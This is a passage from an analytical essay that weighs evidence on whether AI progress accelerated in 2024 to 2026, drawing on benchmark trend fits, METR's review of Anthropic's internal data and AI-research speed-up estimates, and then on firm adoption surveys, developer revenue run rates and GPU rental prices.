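where σ is the logistic function and γ is the ceiling. Such a curve is steepest at its inflection point, after which the gains shrink. The paper dates this point to June 6, 2025. The mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

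This comparison favors the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. A miss of half an hour on the newest model adds 900 to the sum of squared errors, while a tenfold miss on GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, adds almost nothing. The S-curve did well mainly by fitting the last few models.

The forecast soon failed. It implied a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection, and METR's scores put the longest horizon at about 90 minutes in April 2025 and 110 in July. The paper's data ended with a model from November 19, 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, and by December 19 METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model's horizon, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Cotra reported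 that by March 2026 the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

Part of that difference comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it to about 5.4 hours, still below METR's more cautious estimates for Opus 4.6, which are a little over 7 hours.

The paper's second model has separate S-curves for base ability and reasoning:

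time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

For models without reasoning, the last term is zero. The inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so scores from early 2026 can't refute it.

The results from the second half of the year also count against the prediction that progress would level off, though less decisively. Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record in June 2026, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when Epoch AI's data end. The record was then 2 points below the trend for reasoning models, but within the 90% prediction interval. A two-month pause is also not unusual, since more than three months passed between the records of o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gains that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November also suggest that progress on checkable tasks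 had not levelled off around the predicted date.

A later plateau remains possible. The paper proves that the product of several S-curves with regularly spaced inflections grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection. Past growth therefore can't show whether another advance on the scale of reasoning will follow. METR avoids fitting a logistic curve for a related reason. When the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in the scores can greatly change the estimated ceiling, so the data can't reliably predict a particular plateau or rule one out.

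The measured pace of progress increased, but only some kinds of progress are known to have sped up. The measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and they are not independent. A doubling of the pace is a reasonable central estimate for the ECI, but the data are not enough to establish when the acceleration happened, what caused it or what curve it follows.

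### When researchers noticed

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), was the first to publicly note a possible speed-up, eleven months after Epoch AI's estimated date for the break and six months after the first reasoning model. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) still described the speed-up as possible, with a doubling time of four months in 2024 instead of seven.

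Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw a smaller change, putting the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By that count, progress in 2024 was only slightly faster than before. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress in 2025, but concluded in August that it was probably only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

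Epoch AI made its first estimates of the break more than a year and a half after the break's estimated date, and it compared the eight curves two years after that date.

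## Whether progress accelerated again in 2025 and 2026

Researchers took almost a year to notice the 2024 acceleration, but they began arguing about a second one within weeks of the first unusual score, in April 2026. They were faster partly because Anthropic was already checking its own models for a break in the trend. The estimates that followed show how much anyone could have known at each point.

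### One model above the line

Anthropic checks for a break in the trend by calculating a slope ratio on the AECI from the models that set a record. In April, the result depended almost entirely on Claude Mythos Preview, a model known mainly for its hacking ability. Todd described its score as about six months of progress in two months.

Two of Todd's four explanations had some direct support. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so the score could be a fluke or the company catching up. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger and had needed an unusual amount of computing power to train. The third explanation, that the model had learned general skills for long tasks, could only show up in its successors. Todd doubted the fourth, that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research enough to matter. Even if AI made researchers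 1.6 times as productive, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell.

Some outsiders estimated that Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's own ECI, which seemed to contradict the AECI. But a reader of Todd's essay pointed out that these estimates were Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale to compare the model with OpenAI's and Google's. The same score was therefore well above Anthropic's old trend but about level with the industry's, as one would expect if Anthropic was catching up.

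Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, was back near the old trend line. By the company's calculation, its record models up to Opus 4.6 had gained 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than one month ahead. The return to near the old line looked like evidence for a one-off jump from a bigger model, but it did not change the slope ratio, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so set no record. At the old rate, no model would have beaten Mythos Preview for about five months, and until then the ratio would have continued to reflect that one exceptional model.

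Time horizons also seemed to be growing faster than forecast, though the measurements were far noisier. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra had forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings Cotra expected in a year had apparently happened in two months. Cotra thought the forecast already looked much too low but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

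Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. In June, Claude Fable 5 was roughly on the existing trend for reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's figures. By midsummer there was a possible break at one company but no sign of a second one across the industry.

### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's February risk report focused on whether AI could fully automate research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence didn't show this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. A company that checks only for full automation could miss AI that doubles its researchers'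 pace.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster but, as Benzinga (2026) reported, not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer captured all the improvement.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty was many times larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so the data couldn't establish the public claim that the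 figure was below two.

The published estimates then rose. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the document released with Opus 5.5 in the early autumn, and about 1.7 from the one for a smaller Haiku model. The November figure, which included data from more unreleased models, was 1.9. These estimates drew on a growing and overlapping set of scores, so they aren't independent confirmations.

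### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so they analysed Anthropic's own scores for those models.

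Unlike earlier outside analysts, METR could date each model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, which largely avoids distortion from changes in release schedules.

METR's slope ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in the year from October 2025 as it would have made in almost two years at its earlier pace. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the finding is less certain than the 95% interval alone suggests.

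METR suggests that the ratio for all developers is lower, at 1.4, because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster. Most of the METR team still settled on a doubling of the pace for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

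The cause is harder to establish than the ratio. METR was confident that the acceleration had not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Its guess that AI accounted for 80% applies only to the acceleration as of October 2026, because it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

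On METR's account, the pace could stay at about double throughout the year only if AI's contribution grew roughly as fast as the other causes faded. If those causes had not faded, the pace should have kept rising as AI contributed more. One year of scores is too short a record to show whether the rate doubled and then held steady or is still rising.

The evidence that might settle this is mostly secret. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help competitors go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026)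 points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, so the 80% counts as an informed outside judgment.

### One doubling for each company

After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in 2026, that the supposed second acceleration might be the first one reaching Anthropic late. The ECI's pace doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models, which then held the record for a while, began improving faster. Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. That change is visible in the ordinary ECI without any internal data.

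OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress have each doubled once. If both breaks had affected the whole industry, the record would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credits AI assistants with OpenAI's doubling, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the explanation for OpenAI's doubling, large-scale reinforcement learning, wouldn't also explain Anthropic's.

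Unlike METR's headline figure, this explains why Mythos Preview could be far above Anthropic's trend but about on the industry's, why Fable 5 was close to the existing ECI trend, and why the ratio drops to 1.4 when all developers are included. The two breaks are also similar in size, but this is weaker support because both estimates are imprecise.

The delay is the weak point in nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The company may have expanded reinforcement learning only later. METR's finding about compute doesn't exclude this, because Anthropic could have moved computing power from other training to reinforcement learning while the total grew at its usual pace. METR saw figures for each kind of training and may have been able to check this, but readers can't.

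In its answer, METR accepts that much of the late-2025 change had causes other than AI. It disagrees with nostalgebraist mainly about why the pace was still high a year later. If reinforcement learning is the whole explanation, Anthropic's pace should level off at its new rate or fall back, and OpenAI should have no second break. If AI is now the main cause, the pace is likely to keep rising, and companies with similar tools should speed up too.

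Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration shouldn't dismiss the acceleration itself. If AI added little research labor, each unit of research effort produced more progress than people had thought, perhaps because reinforcement learning made gains easier to find. The cause may still affect how long the acceleration lasts, since gains from a new method can run out, whereas AI that improves research may go on improving it.

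### A jump with a smaller change in slope

METR's data can also fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview combined with a moderate rise in the rate of progress. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, agreed, but redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the scores quite well.

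METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15. On dprkay's reading, the new rate would be about 25, and a jump of roughly 4 points would account for the rest of the year's gain. The two readings give the same total for the past year, but their predicted gains differ by 4 points in each future year. If new scores arrive every two months with random errors of 2 points, as in the earlier worked example, it would take ten scores after the jump, or about a year and a half, to distinguish a rate of 25 from one of 29 by 3 standard errors.

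The unreleased models may also add less information than the same number of independent models would. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the faster rate. dprkay took each pair to be versions of one underlying model at different stages of training. If so, the two models in each pair probably have similar errors, and counting them separately exaggerates the evidence for a steeper slope.

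A jump would strengthen Todd's explanation that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model. METR found that training compute had not grown faster, which counts against a sustained increase, but one large model could still have landed above the trend line without changing the long-run growth rate. The ratio of 1.63 is within METR's interval, so dprkay's version still includes a substantial acceleration.

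### How much AI would have to contribute

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much faster researchers would have to improve algorithms if AI had doubled the overall pace of AI progress. In Cotra's model, capability depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If computing power accounts for a third of total growth and keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast for total growth to double. If it accounts for half, they must improve 3 times as fast.

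Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress through labor alone would then take 4 times as much effective labor, and tripling it would take 9 times as much. Cotra used this range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labor required grows over time. Cotra guessed that it was now about 10 times as much, close to what Anthropic's staff informally reported.

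That is far more than the 1.6 that Todd used in the spring. Cotra's formula turns 1.6 into an overall speed-up of a little under 1.2, nearly the same as Todd's result, so the two differ over how much labor AI adds rather than how labor affects progress. For METR's attribution to be right under this model, AI's contribution to research labor must have grown about sixfold in roughly half a year, or the spring estimate must have been much too low. The square-root rule could also be wrong, and if labor matters more than experiments, a smaller increase would be enough.

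In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. They put this five months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI-driven progress that some of them had helped write. They all now expected AI to reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones.

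According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Such a large change of view shows how surprising METR's estimate was, but the new forecasts use that estimate as an input, so they aren't further evidence that it is right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gave weight to METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That finding also rests partly on redacted evidence.

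### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that its own pace of progress had not changed much. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a Decrypt article from that month, an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

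The steady index fits nostalgebraist's view that there was no second break across the industry. It also shows that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up the company's progress. But Google DeepMind's index and the AECI contain different tests, so their slopes aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic may use AI more effectively. Argon's score is as ambiguous as Mythos Preview's was in April, since a single model above the line can be a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

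A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior executives, gave a different impression, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both accounts can be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a large share of the work just to keep progress at its old rate. More frequent releases can also come from a faster schedule rather than faster progress. Without new index values, the interview is weak evidence that the pace had changed since October.

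### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

METR's November 20 update put the doubling time of time horizons at 3.6 months. In January, METR had calculated 89 days, or about 2.9 months, for the period since 2024. The two estimates use task suites that differ too much to show that progress slowed, but the newer figure doesn't suggest a second acceleration either. The title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

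The models' weak results on judgment are relevant to the cause of any acceleration. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when a researcher chooses a new direction. METR's assessment of Anthropic had likewise found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. AI could still speed up a laboratory by running experiments that people choose, but relying on people to choose them would limit the speedup.

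Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with records of how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with the companies' estimates for real internal work. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model from any company on September 1, the benchmark-based horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

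Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor neat tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messy. But the 26.7 hours is partly an extrapolation, because METR's earlier suite had few tasks that long. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no model could complete. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible for lack of information or access, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies.

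A large gap between horizons on benchmarks and on real work is weak evidence about acceleration, because if real-work horizons were always one-thirtieth as long, both would double at the same rate. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. This is evidence that benchmark gains carry over only partly to real work. But employees choose which tasks to give a model, and they are likely to give it harder ones as it improves, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length.

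Naam had no comparable records from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Comparing horizons on Anthropic's internal research tasks from before and after October 2025 would test whether they rose along with the AECI.

### When progress counts as doubled

Anthropic has to judge this evidence because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automating research caused the increase, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

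Whether progress accelerated depends on which earlier rate is used as the baseline. The table shows METR's recent rate of about 29 points a year divided by several possible baselines.

| Baseline | Earlier rate, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's line through Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Rate implied by METR's ratio | about 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Rate from Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview | nearly 16 | 1.8 |
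| Hypothetical fast stretch | 18 | 1.6 |

The first three rates may come from slightly different editions of the AECI, so the ratios are approximate. But the same recent progress falls above or below the threshold depending on small differences in the baseline.

METR's baseline is an average over a year and a half, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. The fastest rate can't be lower than the average, so the policy sets a stricter test. Noise makes it stricter still, because the fastest of several noisy estimates tends to be higher than the true rate. Suppose the true rate was always 15 points a year and an analyst estimated it separately for each of three years, with six models a year and errors of 2 points. The fastest of the three estimates would average about 17.4, and a true doubling to 30 would appear as a ratio of only 1.7. Requiring a rate to last longer before it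 counts as "sustained" would reduce this bias, but Anthropic's history is short.

However, if AI was already speeding up research by the summer of 2025, a baseline that runs to October 2025 includes some of the acceleration it is supposed to help detect. Ending the baseline sooner avoids this but leaves fewer models for estimating the old rate. It also gives more weight to the slow stretch before late 2025, if that stretch falls inside the shorter period.

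Comparing the current pace with what it would be today without AI gives a different answer. Anthropic made that comparison in August and put the speed-up below two. Lifland and colleagues also derived a figure below two, 1.7, from METR's estimate that the pace had doubled relative to the past. Anthropic's statement and METR's finding can therefore both be correct.

nostalgebraist's objection affects the second condition. If reinforcement learning would have raised Anthropic's pace by half without any help from AI, a doubling would leave AI responsible for a factor of only 1.33. On METR's attribution the factor is about 1.7. By Cotra's account, the policy requires AI to be a plausible cause of the acceleration and doesn't say how much of the doubling it must explain, so Anthropic could cross the threshold with AI's own contribution well short of two.

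## Usage, revenue and computing prices

Naam's comparison suggests that benchmarks overstate what models do in ordinary work. Records of use and spending come from that work, so they can show whether faster progress on tests reaches anyone. Statistical agencies survey firms about AI, developers count users and report revenue, and the owners of AI chips charge rent for them. All these series tend to rise when models improve, but each can also jump or bend while the models stay the same. Revenue from paid use, for example, is the product of four quantities:

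revenue = customers × tasks per customer × tokens per task × price per token

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers bill most heavy use by the token. A more capable model can attract customers and take on more of their tasks, but so can a cheaper or better advertised one. Revenue and computing prices often change for technical or commercial reasons.

### A reworded survey question

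The main official figures on AI use by US firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, whose results are published every two weeks. From September 2023 to October 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm had recently used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it replaced those words with "any of its business functions". According to the research organization EIG, the share of firms using AI had risen gradually from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. Under the new question, the share was 17.3%.

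At the average pace since early 2024, those 7 extra points would have taken more than two years. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms that used AI in marketing, administration or finance, uses that the old question left out. In a European Union survey that asks about each purpose separately, only about 21% of firms using AI use it in production. The old wording was also vague. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives the example of a software company, which doesn't produce goods the way a factory does.

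The rewording can also distract from a possible break in the older data. *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* (Poleg) fitted two joined lines to the old series alone and found that adoption sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls the result exploratory because the date came from a search. Even a real acceleration wouldn't be good evidence of better models, since new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve that steepens early.

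To join the two series properly, the bureau would have to give each wording to a random half of the firms for a few rounds. Without such an overlap, an analyst has to guess. Subtracting 7 points from the new figures assumes that the extra users are a fixed group, so adoption should keep rising by 4.4 points a year. Dividing by 1.7 assumes that they grow in proportion, so the new series should rise by about 7.6 points a year. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, adoption would rise by 1.7 points under the first assumption and 2.9 under the second. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption in those months between 17% and 20%, a range wide enough to fit either rise.

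Changing what the survey counts has an even larger effect than changing the question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raised the figure to 32%. Surveys of workers put use on the job at 35% to 40%. These figures are compatible, but a chart that switched from one to another would appear to show a sharp acceleration.

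### Users and tokens

User counts give equal weight to someone who asks one question a month and someone who works with a model all day, provided both meet the developer's definition of an active user. They are also weak evidence of what people would pay. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free. A developer can raise its count by opening a free version or adding an assistant to a product people already use, and merging products can also change the count. Anthropic began combining its office agent, Cowork, with its chat application in September 2026, so anyone who used both could be counted once instead of twice.

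The number of people who use AI can stay steady while they use it more often. In the last quarter of 2025, Gallup found that the share of US employees who used AI at least a few times a year was flat, while daily use rose from 10% to 12%.

Token counts reflect both heavier use and changes in how models work. A reasoning model may use thousands of tokens to produce a short answer. An agent, which carries out a task through many actions, rereads its earlier work as it goes. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, ten steps require 55,000 tokens and forty steps require 820,000, about 15 times as many.

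Suppose 100 requests use 1,000 tokens each, and then five of them become forty-step agent tasks that use about 820,000 tokens each. Total tokens rise about 42-fold, although the number of requests is the same. The five tasks may be worth much more than the questions they replaced, but the token count doesn't show whether total value also rose 42-fold, or whether the agent finished the tasks.

The average price per token can fall without any price cut, because it weights each price by the number of tokens bought at that price. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that tokens rose by 79% in a month while the average price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%. EconoTimes reads this as sharper price competition, but a shift towards cheaper models could produce nearly the same figures. For example, if half of October's tokens came from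 a model costing $10 per million and half from one costing $0.50, and the cheaper model accounted for all the growth in November, the average price would fall by 40% and spending would rise by 7.5% with both prices unchanged.

### What a run rate measures

In the spring, Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google, had grown 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) extends the comparison to August, when the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had risen from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion. Because Anthropic's figure dates from July and OpenAI's from August, the annualized growth rate depends on the date assigned to the total. It is 6.5 times for late August and 8.6 times for the end of July.

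These are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains Anthropic's method from the company's filing for its share sale:

run rate = 13 × usage fees from the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

A single project that costs a customer $100 million in the four weeks used to calculate the run rate adds $1.3 billion to it, even if the customer never repeats the project. A fast-growing company's run rate is also far above its revenue for the past year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), but its run rate at the end of that year was $9 billion. Comparing its October 2026 run rate of $81 billion with its 2025 revenue therefore gives 18-fold growth, while comparing the two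 run rates gives ninefold growth.

The next table uses figures from You and Bye and from Ehsan. Its $47 billion figure for late May comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| January to late May | $9 billion to $47 billion | 53 times |
| Late May to end of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 7 times |
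| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 1.7 times |
| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 4.9 times |

Annualizing a short period magnifies whatever happened in it, so the last two rows are weak evidence of a stall or a recovery. Accounting revenue is steadier. It rose about 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Growth did slow, but not necessarily because technical progress slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter.

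### Two steady firms and an accelerating total

The growth rate of several firms' combined revenue can rise even if no individual firm's growth rate does. For example, this happens if one firm starts with revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with revenue of 1 and grows tenfold every year.

| Year | Slower firm | Faster firm | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
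| 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | |
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | 49 | 100 | 149 | 6.2 times |
| 3 | 171.5 | 1,000 | 1,171.5 | 7.9 times |

Total growth in each year is the average of the two firms' growth, weighted by their shares at the start of that year. In the first year that is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 10, or 4.8. The faster firm's share rises from 20% to 85% over the three years, so the average moves toward 10. This is a composition effect, a change in a total that comes only from the shifting shares of its parts.

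Todd suspected that something similar was happening, since OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. The published figures allow a rough check. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Todd's figure of 4.7 times for the two companies' total growth implies that OpenAI's run rate grew about 3.9 times, to $21 billion. If both companies had repeated their 2025 growth in 2026, the total would have grown 5.4 times.

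Parekh puts OpenAI's run rate in late November at about $70 billion. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion from the end of October gives a total about five times that at the start of the year, a pace of 6 to 7 times a year. The shift in shares therefore explains a good part of the apparent acceleration from 4.7 times a year, but not all of it. OpenAI stayed close to its 2025 pace, while Anthropic grew faster than its own, almost entirely because of growth before August. Over the next three months, the combined total grew at about 4.3 times a year, slightly slower than in 2025.

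The sum is approximate because the two companies may not count revenue the same way. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic's gross accounting makes its revenue look larger relative to that of companies that report net. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80. If this difference is constant, it doesn't affect a company's own growth rate, but it does change the company's weight in the total. The sum also leaves out Google, so a customer who moves from Google to Anthropic raises the total without spending more on AI.

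### Price cuts, shortages and new products

Better technology can temporarily lower revenue. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic states in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Customers who switched would have to run about two thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue from them to stay level. And a developer can raise revenue without changing its model by putting a free feature behind a subscription.

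When a developer has more demand than computing power, its revenue depends on when new data centers open. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in three months in early 2026, and Todd expected a shortage of computing power to end that growth. During such a shortage, a better model leads to longer queues, tighter usage limits or higher prices. Revenue may then jump when new chips arrive, months after the model improved.

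New products can make an existing ability available to people who couldn't easily use it before. You and Bye note that GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold. They think coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Revenue can then jump like the score on an all-or-nothing test, because a small improvement that makes an agent reliable enough to use can lead to a lot of new spending at once. The surge would be weak evidence of how soon the next threshold will come.

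Even so, Todd calls revenue the hardest "benchmark" to game. Persuading thousands of companies to keep paying is harder than training a model to score well on a test, particularly when free open-weight models compete for the same work. That competition also tends to keep prices below what the work is worth to the customer.

Paid use can also be a distorted measure. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so one contract can change the revenue trend. Another 5% to 7% came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules, and some outside experts suspect that many of them were using Claude's answers to train rival models. Half of the Fortune 500 pay the company at least $100,000 a year, but those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it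 in the third quarter. A large firm can keep paying that much for a while without finding out what it gets in return.

### The rental price of chips

Companies can rent AI chips by the hour, and Todd treats the rental price as another possible sign of acceleration. If AI workers become more valuable, people should be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rented for about $2 an hour in the spring of 2026 and could, by Todd's estimate, run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. The price of computing power had been falling by about 30% a year as newer chips became more efficient. It then rose by 30% in four months, to 46% above its previous trend.

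The rise did not quickly reverse. IntuitionLabs found that one provider, Runpod, raised its H100 price from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October. But the measured price depends heavily on which source an analyst uses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the same month, 29% above the transaction price. Switching from transaction prices to advertised rates would create a jump about as large as the one Todd described.

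SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes two rules for avoiding such artefacts. The index is designed not to move just because a source joins or leaves, and its software rejects any single price that jumps implausibly far. The second rule reduces false alarms but can delay recognition of a genuine price rise, because a sudden rise can also look implausible at first.

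Even a well-measured price reflects supply as much as demand. It can rise because manufacturers deliver too few chips, or because developers with ample money from investors bid for chips to train future models. Ehsan notes that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, get back some of what they invest in Anthropic as spending on their clouds, which makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without those investments.

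The timing of price rises is poor evidence as well. The investor Tunguz reports that the rental price of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose by 114% in six weeks, and that every major model release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in its price. But major releases come every few weeks, so almost any price jump will closely follow one. A stricter test would compare price changes after releases with changes over randomly chosen weeks.

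### Separating wider adoption from greater ability

You and Bye distinguish between revenue growth from progress and growth from diffusion, the spread of existing abilities to more users. They expect revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow.

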